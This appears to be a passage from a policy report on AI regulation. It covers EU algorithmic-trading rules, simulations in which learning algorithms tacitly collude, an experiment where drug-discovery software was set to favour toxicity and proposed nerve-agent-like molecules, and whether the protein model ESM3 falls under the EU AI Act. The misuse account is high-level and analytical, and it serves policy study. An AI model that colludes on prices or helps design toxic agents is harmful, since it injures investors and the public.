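The European Union imposes similar duties in Article 17 of its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018. The directive's *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms* requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its national regulator and the regulator of each venue where it does so. The firm must test and monitor its systems, set trading limits and prevent orders that could disrupt the market. It must also prevent anyone from using the systems for market abuse, such as placing fake orders to mislead other traders, so the law covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents. The national regulator can demand details of the firm's strategies, limits and tests at any time.

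The technical standard for these duties, RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016). It takes a firm through an algorithm's whole working life:

- **Testing.** The firm tests the algorithm before first use and before any substantial update, as *Preventing and detecting disorderly trading* (2018) notes. It does so away from the live market, then releases the algorithm under preset caps on matters such as the size of its positions.
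- **Monitoring.** Staff watch orders in real time, and automatic alerts must reach them within five seconds of a problem.
- **Kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue immediately.
- **Annual self-assessment.** The firm reviews its algorithms and controls every year. Its risk staff write a validation report, which internal auditors check.

Proper testing of Knight's 2005 change could have revealed the broken counter. A kill function alone would have helped less, because Knight's orders became trades almost at once and someone also had to stop the router from sending more. Britain has kept very similar duties since leaving the EU, including in the PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading*, which applies to banks and the largest investment firms.

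A mistake at Citigroup's London business in May 2022 tested these controls. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The sales briefly pushed down share prices in several European markets. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. They found that no control would have rejected the whole order and that the trader could dismiss a warning without reading all of it.

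The structure of financial markets makes this kind of regulation possible. Traders reach an exchange through firms that regulators have licensed and can punish, and those firms can change or disconnect the software. Every order passes through a system where a simple limit can catch a fault nobody predicted. A runaway algorithm affects prices and positions within seconds, so the firm and the exchange soon have a reason to act. Firms can also test an algorithm safely on past or simulated prices.

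### Algorithms that learn to collude

The selling program of 2010 and Knight's router followed fixed instructions. An order limit works equally well on software that learns from data, because it applies to the order regardless of how the software produced it. The limit offers little protection when each order looks normal and the harm comes from the overall pattern.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) that firms relying on similar models or data may build up similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that models might collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending it, and that a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in February 2025 that AI agents told to maximise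 profit could converge on coordinated manipulation. Both were describing possibilities they had not observed.

Most of the evidence on collusion comes from simulations. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated firms that repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each firm used Q-learning, in which an algorithm tries different actions, keeps estimating how profitable each one is in each situation, and gradually favours the best. The algorithms were not instructed to cooperate and could not communicate, yet prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, much as it does in a human cartel.

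Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the method to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders had private information about an asset's value and used Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Other traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker set the price partly from the total orders. The informed traders traded less heavily on what they knew than competition should have led them to. They made larger profits, and the price stayed further from the true value than it would have under competition.

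They did so in two ways. When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned to retaliate against aggressive rivals, as in Calvano's simulations. When there was a lot of it, an algorithm that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck tended to stop trying such trades. All the algorithms shared this bias, so they all became too cautious. The second route would be harder to police, because it involves no retaliation for an investigator to find.

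Live markets differ from these simulations. Calvano's algorithms faced rivals that used the same method, and typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. Real traders face changing conditions and many kinds of competitor, and few firms would let an untrained algorithm lose money for that long. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing behaviour. Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with just two stations, only if both had adopted the software. That is consistent with algorithms learning to avoid competition, but the researchers couldn't inspect the software, and a petrol station has far fewer rivals than a trader in a large company's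 shares.

If algorithms did learn to collude in live trading, the existing rules would be hard to apply. Competition law generally looks for an agreement or some contact between firms, and here there might be neither. A firm testing its algorithm alone would not see how it behaves with its rivals' algorithms. Investors might trade at slightly worse prices for years without anything triggering an alert. EU law requires high-frequency firms to keep records of all their orders, which could help a regulator find the pattern. The regulator would still have to show which firm had broken which rule.

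### When many firms use the same supplier

Financial firms often buy AI models from outside suppliers. In a 2024 survey of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named. A firm that trades with someone else's general-purpose model is still responsible for its orders, but it usually can't retrain the model or learn much about how the developer built it. Count Your Pennies Ltd had the same problem with its recruitment tool. ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, covers outsourcing, governance and testing in its guidance on supervising algorithmic trading.

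Regulators have also gained powers over the suppliers themselves. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and the amended text of Article 17 published by Better Regulation requires trading systems to meet the Act's resilience standards. It also lets European authorities designate critical technology suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was a specialist developer of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though the big cloud companies also sell access to such models.

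Britain's regime for critical third parties also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the financial regulators can then set rules for its services, demand information and give it directions. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and urged it to do so by the end of the year. The committee also wanted regulators to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. In the United States, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on outsourcing by investment advisers in June 2025.

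The European and British regimes deal mainly with resilience, such as whether a supplier can withstand a cyber-attack or restore its service after a failure. But a model that is running normally can still produce the same mistaken sell signal for fifty asset managers. This could happen even if the supplier met every resilience standard and each manager stayed within its own trading limits, leaving the exchange's power to pause trading as the main protection.

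## A drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

Drug companies use AI to propose new molecules and to predict how each would behave in the body. Medicines regulators already decide which drugs companies may test and sell, and a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, bans the use of poisons as weapons. The UK government's reasoning suggests that existing regulators should be able to handle a narrow AI system in a field already regulated this way. But in an experiment published in 2022, a small American company showed that its software could propose toxic molecules without giving medicines regulators or the treaty's enforcers a reason to investigate.

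### The experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its scientists had never considered the question. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes what they did next.

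The company's software proposes molecules, predicts their properties and scores them, then uses the scores to find better candidates. Predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score. For the conference, chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina set the software to favour toxicity instead. It proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on an ordinary computer several years old. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Many others were new, and the software predicted that many of these would be more toxic than one of the best-known nerve agents.

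Urbina told Scientific American that the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before", so anyone monitoring the company's computers that night would have seen nothing unusual.

Ekins and Urbina didn't shortlist, make or test any of the molecules. With two co-authors, they described the work in a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, and they also briefed the White House science office. They suggested that developers vet users before giving them access to such models. Developers could also offer the models only through an online interface, which could limit what users ask for and how many molecules they receive.

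### What the experiment did not show

The 40,000 results were only predictions. The model estimates toxicity from data on molecules that have been tested, and its estimates are less reliable for molecules unlike them. The known agents among the results suggest that the search was finding toxic molecules, but they don't confirm the scores of the new molecules, some of which may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make.

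Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, judged the real-world threat to be "very, very low". He argued that such models can't reliably predict whether a molecule is feasible to make, and that the world already has enough chemical weapons without new ones designed using AI. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help people develop weapons.

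In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a group of expert advisers. According to the report, making warfare agents has historically required ingredients, specialised equipment and practical skill gained through long experience. Some AI tools now help chemists plan a synthesis, the series of reactions that produces a molecule. The advisers conclude that these tools can lower the technical barriers to planning and save time. But the tools don't supply the ingredients, and a person with a plan may still lack the skill to carry it out.

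Experts at an international conference on the convention were more worried. Their main message on AI, according to *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, was that openly available planning tools can let people with limited knowledge of chemistry make substances that only professionals could make before. The 2022 experiment is not evidence for that claim, because it ended with a list of molecules. If the sceptics are right, the danger is small today mainly because of obstacles in the laboratory, but it still matters whether any authority would notice if those obstacles shrank.

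### Which law would have noticed

If a customer with the same software had wanted a weapon, medicines regulators would have been unlikely to find out, because they usually first review a drug when a company applies to test it in people. The company must then submit the results of animal safety tests and explain how it makes the drug, but regulators have little reason to ask which software suggested the molecule. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development explicitly excludes drug discovery. This is reasonable for protecting patients, because the tests on the molecule matter more than how it was found.

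The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers far more. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living processes. Such a chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or research, and has only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Under this test, called the general purpose criterion, a water company may keep tonnes of a poisonous gas to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon if someone fills a shell with it. The test also applies to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals.

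The ban therefore doesn't depend on a list. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that wasn't on the treaty's lists, but the ban still covered it. Member states added its chemical family to the lists the following year. *Looking ahead* (2024), an article on how the treaty's checks should adapt, credits the criterion with keeping future threats within the ban. The ban would also cover any of the 40,000 molecules if someone made it as a weapon.

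The treaty's routine monitoring is much narrower than its ban. The treaty has three lists of chemicals (schedules), and member states must declare facilities that handle the listed chemicals above set amounts. For example, they must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the third list. Inspectors visit declared facilities, including some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. A company that only runs software has nothing to declare. A member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but it would need some reason to suspect the site. The treaty binds only states, which have to pass their own laws to bind companies and individuals.

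In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, punishable by up to life in prison. The Act applies to the user of the software and doesn't require its maker to ask what customers are doing. It too depends on purpose, and a court might not accept that a list of molecules on a computer amounts to developing a weapon. Prosecutors could instead charge a would-be terrorist with preparing a terrorist act, an offence under the Terrorism Act 2006 that someone can commit before making anything. Either way, the police must discover the plan and prosecutors must prove what the person intended.

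Precursor controls regulate the sale of ingredients. Under Britain's Poisons Act 1972, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and ingredients for explosives, and sellers must report suspicious transactions. These rules apply however the buyer got a design, and they take effect when the buyer first needs physical materials. Of all the laws discussed here, they seem the most likely to stop an amateur. But they cover only listed substances, and a buyer working in a real laboratory would have an innocent explanation for many orders.

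Someone might also pay others to do the chemistry. In a cloud laboratory, automated equipment carries out experiments that customers send as instructions over the internet. The OPCW report cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, that found 15 organisations offering such services. Their customers don't have to buy or handle the chemicals, so an authority that monitors only sales of chemicals and equipment would see only part of this activity. But the laboratory could check its orders, much as some makers of synthetic DNA check theirs.

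Export controls can apply directly to the model's maker. The Australia Group, whose members are 42 countries and the European Union, agrees common lists of precursors, equipment and related software and technology that exporters need a licence to send abroad. The lists don't name drug-design software, but British law also requires a licence for unlisted software if the exporter knows, suspects or has heard from the government that the recipient wants it for chemical weapons. This duty applies when the software leaves the country, including by download, so it does little about ordinary domestic sales. The controls on listed software also generally exempt anything already in the public domain.

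None of these laws applied to the company's overnight run, because it involved no drug trial, chemicals, criminal purpose or export. A hostile customer in the same country could have done the same work and probably would not have faced a check until they ordered ingredients.

### Authority over chemicals and authority over software

The danger came from a use the software's maker never intended. As with software that finds flaws in computer code, a program that did its intended task better would also be more useful to an attacker, so the intended-use test in device law would offer little protection here.

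Authority over a field does not necessarily include authority over the tools used in it, a distinction the UK government misses when it claims that an existing regulator can usually handle a narrow system. Countries that have fully implemented the convention already prohibit every hostile use of a toxic chemical, so this field has the kind of law that Wang and colleagues recommend, aimed at uses and consequences. Yet none of the authorities discussed here routinely checks who is using a molecule-design program, tests what it can do or requires its maker to restrict access.

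Medicines regulators would be poorly suited to that job, because they specialise in protecting patients and have little experience of weapons. A compute threshold would be no better, because software that runs on an old personal computer would fall far below any threshold meant for the most powerful chatbots. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover an enormous amount of harmless software.

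The sceptics' objections are also reasons against requiring a licence for every drug-discovery program. Many companies use these programs for ordinary research, and the hardest part of making a weapon is still subject to controls on ingredients. Requiring providers to verify their users and refuse plainly dangerous requests would be much less of a burden, and the people who ran the experiment proposed something similar. It would do little about open-source programs, which anyone can install and run privately. For those programs, and for any designs that already exist, a new duty would be better placed on whoever supplies the ingredients or carries out the synthesis.

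### What the OPCW and governments have done about AI

The OPCW gave its 15 advisers a one-year mandate for 2025. They came from universities, the technology and chemical industries and the organisation's own Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW report states that the organisation "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI", but the advisers suggest that it could contribute to certification standards intended to prevent misuse in chemistry.

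Two of the advisers' 16 recommendations deal directly with misuse of design software. One is that the OPCW should keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, especially tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and warn those companies about the risks. The other is that it should develop a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access for sensitive requests. As possible safeguards, the advisers mention checks on users, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. The companies could ignore all of this, since the report (OPCW, 2026) is technical advice and leaves the political decisions to the OPCW's Director-General and member states.

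Other recommendations would use AI to support the treaty. The OPCW could use the same kinds of tools to search for dangerous chemicals and production routes missing from its lists, before someone else finds them. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations to the OPCW use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and a single declaration can run to more than 2,000 pages. Staff have to enter the data by hand. The advisers want to use AI to digitise these records and help staff find discrepancies, such as an export that one country declared but its trading partner never declared as an import. This would strengthen the monitoring of chemicals but would not show who was using design software.

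National governments have mostly met and exchanged warnings. DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety* reports a meeting attended by China's National Authority, which handles the country's dealings with the OPCW. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, spoke of the need to reduce the risk of misuse, including by non-state groups. Britain hosted an international conference in London on destroying chemical weapons. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* quotes Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an American defence official, as saying that advanced AI, automated chemistry and other technologies were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to getting and using chemical weapons. She called for closer work with industry. Neither meeting is reported to have created a legal duty for makers of design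 software.

The OPCW may also struggle to maintain its existing work. *Tehran Accuses Washington of Obstructing the OPCW* (Shorouk News, 2026) reported that member states were late in paying their 2026 contributions and that the United States had not paid most of its annual share of about €17 million. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias, had warned that without the money she might have to suspend some monitoring, destruction and technical assistance in 2027.

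## The protein model ESM3 under the EU AI Act

The program that proposed toxic molecules ran on an old computer, and hardly any law placed duties on its maker. Some protein models are built with much larger training runs, closer in scale to those used for chatbots. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of large models regardless of how customers use them, but only if the models count as general-purpose. ESM3 is a good test of that condition because it is a large model that works only with proteins.

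### What ESM3 does

ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, is a biological foundation model, meaning a large AI system trained on biological data that performs many tasks within biology. It works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence is their order. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines the protein's function.

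In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained ESM3. They converted each protein into tokens, the small units that a language model reads. Some tokens stand for amino acids, some for the local shape of the chain, and some for keywords that describe function. They then trained the model on billions of proteins by hiding a random selection of tokens and having it predict them.

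ESM3 learned to complete any part of this description from any other part, so it can predict a protein's structure from its sequence or propose a sequence that should fold into a given structure. A user can also fix a few atoms, add a keyword and ask for a new protein around those atoms. Biohub's *ESM3*, a copy of the developers' announcement, gives the example of an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The user supplies the few amino acids that carry out the reaction, and ESM3 designs a protein to hold them in place.

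Hayes, Rao and their co-authors tested ESM3 on fluorescent proteins, which make some jellyfish and corals glow. They gave it the positions of a few amino acids that produce the glow and asked for a complete protein. They made 88 of its tens of thousands of candidates in the laboratory. One was unlike any known fluorescent protein and glowed about 50 times more faintly than natural ones. Starting from that design, they produced a protein about as bright as natural ones, with a sequence only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. ESM3 can therefore design working proteins that differ greatly from those in nature, but the researchers had to make and measure the designs to learn which worked.

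### Three versions and their training compute

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 in three sizes, with about 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. According to the company's code repository, anyone who accepts a non-commercial licence can download ESM3-open, a version of the smallest model. Customers use the two larger models through the company's servers, so the company can filter requests and cut off users.

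The AI Act relies partly on training compute, which a simple formula estimates:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is an approximation. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission's guidance includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. For that model, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

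The supplement to the journal version of the ESM3 paper, Hayes (2025), lists the parameters, tokens and compute for each model size. The formula gives compute figures close to those listed.

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Result of the formula (FLOP) | Figure in the supplement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.47 × 10^22 |
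| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^24 |

The most detailed legal study of ESM3 gets one of these figures wrong. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) attribute the largest version's training compute, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, to the smallest version. They conclude that even the smallest version exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP by a factor of ten. To use that much compute, the smallest version, ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters, would have had to train on about 127 trillion tokens, roughly 400 times as many as it did. ESM3-open used about 1/37 of the threshold compute, and the medium version used about a quarter.

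The formula for training compute uses the total number of tokens a model is trained on, including repeats. For the largest ESM3 model, that total is 1.8 trillion. EvolutionaryScale often cites 771 billion, which is the number of unique tokens. Using that number would give 4.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations, less than half the true figure.

EvolutionaryScale also deliberately weakened the open version. According to Hayes, the company removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data, including sequences of viruses, and of organisms and toxins on a US government list of dangerous agents. It also removed 9,462 of the 68,103 function keywords, so that users could not request proteins by terms associated with viruses or toxins.

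The developers then compared the model's predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements. The filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but barely changed it for other proteins, from 0.46 to 0.45. It had less effect on predictions of viral protein structure, where an accuracy score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The outside scientists who reviewed the model for the company all agreed that the benefits of releasing it greatly outweighed the risks.

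### Whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, since a drug company can use it alongside its own testing software. The other two conditions depend on whether a wide range of tasks within one science is wide enough, which is unclear from the Act. The British definition of highly capable narrow AI has the same ambiguity.

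The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, give reasons both for and against classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters "should be considered to display significant generality" if its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Every version of ESM3 fits that description. But recital 99 describes typical general-purpose models as ones that generate text, audio, images or video. Recital 98 also can't settle the question alone, because a large enough weather model could meet its criteria too, and few people would call that general-purpose.

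The European Commission gave its own reading of the Act in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a developer deciding whether it has legal duties will probably start with them.

Under the indicative test in paragraph 17, the developer must have used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. (A 2023 US order used the same threshold for biological models but did not require them to generate language.) Freshfields, a law firm, points out that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The medium version of ESM3 would have exceeded that threshold, but ESM3-open would not.

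The Commission explains the language requirement in paragraph 19. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". A modality is a type of data, such as text or images. The explanation refers to speech, which suggests the Commission meant human language.

On that reading, the largest version of ESM3 meets the compute part of the test but not the language part, and the other two versions meet neither. The medium version designed the fluorescent protein, so a model can do striking work in biology with about a quarter of the compute that the Commission's test requires.

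Qureshi and colleagues overstate slightly when they claim that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage. Users can prompt the model with function keywords, which its developers took from English descriptions in scientific databases. But choosing keywords from a fixed list is very different from conversation and probably wouldn't satisfy paragraph 17.

The guidelines also list models that are too narrow to count as general-purpose, such as those that only play chess or video games, or only model the weather or other physical systems. A model that only transcribes speech is also excluded, even if it used enough compute. The physical systems example is a weak match for ESM3, although Qureshi and colleagues think it is a close one. A weather model only makes forecasts, while ESM3 predicts structures, proposes sequences, labels functions and designs new proteins.

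Melissa Hopkins's *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) points to an exception in paragraph 20 of the guidelines that Qureshi and colleagues don't discuss. A model that fails the test in paragraph 17 can still be general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the test is "not an absolute rule" and allows exceptions in both directions. But neither the guidelines nor the Act defines significant generality, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes. ESM3 is therefore probably outside the definition, and a developer could reasonably proceed on that basis, but the Commission could still decide otherwise.

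### Systemic risk and the mention of biological sequences

Classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model would change little by itself. Its developer's basic duties would mainly be to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and respect copyright. These would do little to stop someone from using the model to design a pathogen.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Recital 110 mentions the risk that AI will lower barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones. The Commission's code of practice for these developers also covers biological risks.

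Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest version of ESM3 used about a ninth of that, and ESM3-open used less than a three-thousandth. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

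Annex XIII lists a model's size, training data, abilities, number of users and the types of data it takes in and produces, with biological sequences as an example. Qureshi and colleagues infer from this example, probably correctly, that legislators were thinking about biological risk. But the annex only helps the Commission choose among models that are already general-purpose. It could apply to a chatbot that also reads DNA, but not to a more capable model that reads only DNA.

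Even if the Commission classed ESM3 as a general-purpose model, designating it as a systemic-risk model would be harder than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They treat ESM3's possible usefulness to an attacker as evidence of high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A protein model can't write software or hold a conversation, so EvolutionaryScale could argue that ESM3 falls far short of them. The Commission could reply that Annex XIII allows a different standard for each type of data, and that Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent impact. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

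### The high-risk list and the research exemption

The Act's high-risk rules cover products such as medical devices and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, policing and essential services. Annex III doesn't include protein design. If a company used ESM3 in a device that diagnoses patients, the device could be high-risk, but that wouldn't oblige EvolutionaryScale to check who else uses the model.

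The Commission can add new uses to Annex III without a new law, but only in areas the annex already covers. Biology isn't one of them, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to add it. The high-risk rules also depend on intended use, and no company would describe its protein model as a tool for making weapons.

Separately, the Act exempts models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. This exemption probably doesn't cover the larger versions of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale offers to companies as well as universities. Hopkins reaches the same conclusion about the largest one. The exemption is more likely to cover ESM3-open, whose licence restricts it to non-commercial use, although a company that releases a free version to attract paying customers may not have research as its sole purpose.

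The exemption depends on why the developer made the model, not on what the model can do. If a university trained a model to predict how viruses evolve and posted it online purely for other researchers, the model could be exempt even if it were more dangerous than ESM3.

### Whether ESM3 adds to the danger

The case for bringing ESM3 under the Act depends on how much the model would help someone who wanted to cause harm. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

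They also cite an earlier mathematical model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, in which the attacker must succeed at every step, so several small improvements can combine into a large one. To illustrate with invented numbers, an attacker with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has about a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. If software raises the chance at four of the steps to 60%, the overall chance doubles to about 1.6%. But the overall chance stays close to zero if the attacker has almost no chance at a step that software can't help with, such as obtaining the materials.

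Researchers disagree about how much today's biological AI tools add to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Aidan Peppin and others, which found that the tools are unlikely to add much. They also acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. They rate ESM3-open but don't discuss the data that EvolutionaryScale removed from its training data. This omission weakens their case, because the filtering was meant to reduce the abilities they worry about. It doesn't defeat the case, though, because someone with the weights could try to train the model on the missing data.

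The evidence doesn't show that ESM3 is dangerous enough to justify restricting it. It better supports requiring developers to test such models before release, because they are well placed to find out whether a model is dangerous and nobody else is obliged to. EvolutionaryScale tested ESM3 voluntarily, but another developer could skip the tests.

### Hopkins's two readings of the guidelines

Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the Commission could bring ESM3 under the Act without changing the law. She wants the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, to publish new guidance based on either of two readings of the Act.

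One argument for covering ESM3 is that proteins are a language. Paragraph 17 doesn't specify human language, and Hopkins argues that amino acids combine to create meaning much as words do. The largest version of ESM3 would then pass both parts of the test. But this reading stretches the Commission's reasoning, which is that human language counts because a model can use it to discuss almost anything. A protein sequence only describes a protein. The reading would also leave out the medium and open versions, which used too little compute, and the open version is the only one that an attacker could copy and run in private.

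Hopkins's other reading uses the exception in paragraph 20. She argues that ESM3 communicates in protein sequences, stores biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function, so it has the same kind of generality that the Commission values in language models. This reading is more convincing because it rests on the variety of tasks ESM3 can do. It also doesn't depend on compute, so it could apply to ESM3-open. The word "exceptionally" weakens it, because it suggests occasional exceptions rather than the inclusion of a whole class of scientific models.

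Hopkins extends the second reading to narrower biological models that work well in combination. One model might propose a viral genome, and another might predict how harmful the virus would be. The concern is reasonable, but the argument would cover almost any software. An energy company can feed a weather forecast into a model of electricity prices, and that doesn't make the weather model general-purpose. The Act also lists use in other systems as a condition separate from generality, so meeting that condition doesn't show that a model is general.

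She prefers general guidance to decisions about individual models. If the AI Office examined only the models that came to its attention, it could treat similar models differently and miss others. Her point is strongest for open models, because they can't be recalled after release.

### Four remedies from Qureshi and colleagues

Qureshi and colleagues set out four remedies, which the EU could combine:

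- **Designate ESM3 now.** The Commission would interpret Article 3(63) broadly, class ESM3 as general-purpose, and then use Article 51 to designate it as a systemic risk.
- **Revise the guidelines.** The Commission could drop the language requirement, create an exception to it, or add a test for models that perform many tasks within one field.
- **Amend the Act.** Legislators could let the Commission designate a model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose.
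- **Use other laws.** The EU could add biological models to its export controls, or include duties for their developers in new biosecurity laws such as the proposed Biotech Act.

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. The compute figures make designation less attractive than their paper suggests. The legal case for designating the largest version is strongest, but EvolutionaryScale already controls access to it. ESM3-open is easier to misuse, but it is the least capable version, and the company filtered the model's training data. Designation would also come too late to keep the model's weights private.

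The corrected figures also affect the second remedy. If the Commission removed the language requirement but kept the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the guidelines would cover only the largest of the three versions. A test of generality within one field could cover all three if the Commission also dropped or lowered the threshold for those models.

Amending the Act would take longest, but it is the most direct solution. The Commission could then assess whether a biological model is dangerous without first having to treat it as general-purpose. But legislators would have to define the danger more carefully, because the current standard compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose ones.

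Export controls would fill a gap in the AI Act, which mainly concerns models on the EU market. They would have the same limits as for drug-design software, but could still matter for a future model that its developer hadn't released.

### The case against a wider definition

Calling ESM3 general-purpose would make the term less useful. Wang and colleagues argued that general-purpose models need different handling because nobody can list their uses in advance. ESM3 has varied uses, but they all involve proteins, and a specialist could describe most of them. If performing many tasks within one field were enough to make a model general-purpose, a large weather model that predicts storms, floods and harvests might also qualify, and its developer would have to write a copyright policy.

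A wider definition could also burden research. Laboratories use protein models to study disease and develop medicines, and a university group is unlikely to have a compliance department. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the research exemption would protect academic work. This answers much of the objection but weakens her proposal, because the more academic models the exemption protects, the more freely available models would be exempt, and an attacker could download those as easily as any other.

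The objection about small tools is harder to answer. Hayes reports a test in which several models had to design a protein around a binding site, the place where a protein attaches to another molecule. Each model had 128 attempts at each of 46 sites. The largest version of ESM3 solved about 66% of the tasks after extra training for this kind of task. RFdiffusion, a specialised program that designs protein structures, solved about 48%, with a second program supplying the sequences. The medium version of ESM3 solved 37%, even after the extra training.

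On this task, two specialised programs together did better than a broader model. Qureshi and colleagues name RFdiffusion among the models that the gap in the Act might affect, but a rule based on generality could easily leave it out, since it mainly designs structures. The rule would then cover the medium version of ESM3 but not a tool that is better at this task. The comparison used harmless binding sites and doesn't measure danger, but it shows that breadth is a poor guide to ability at any one task.

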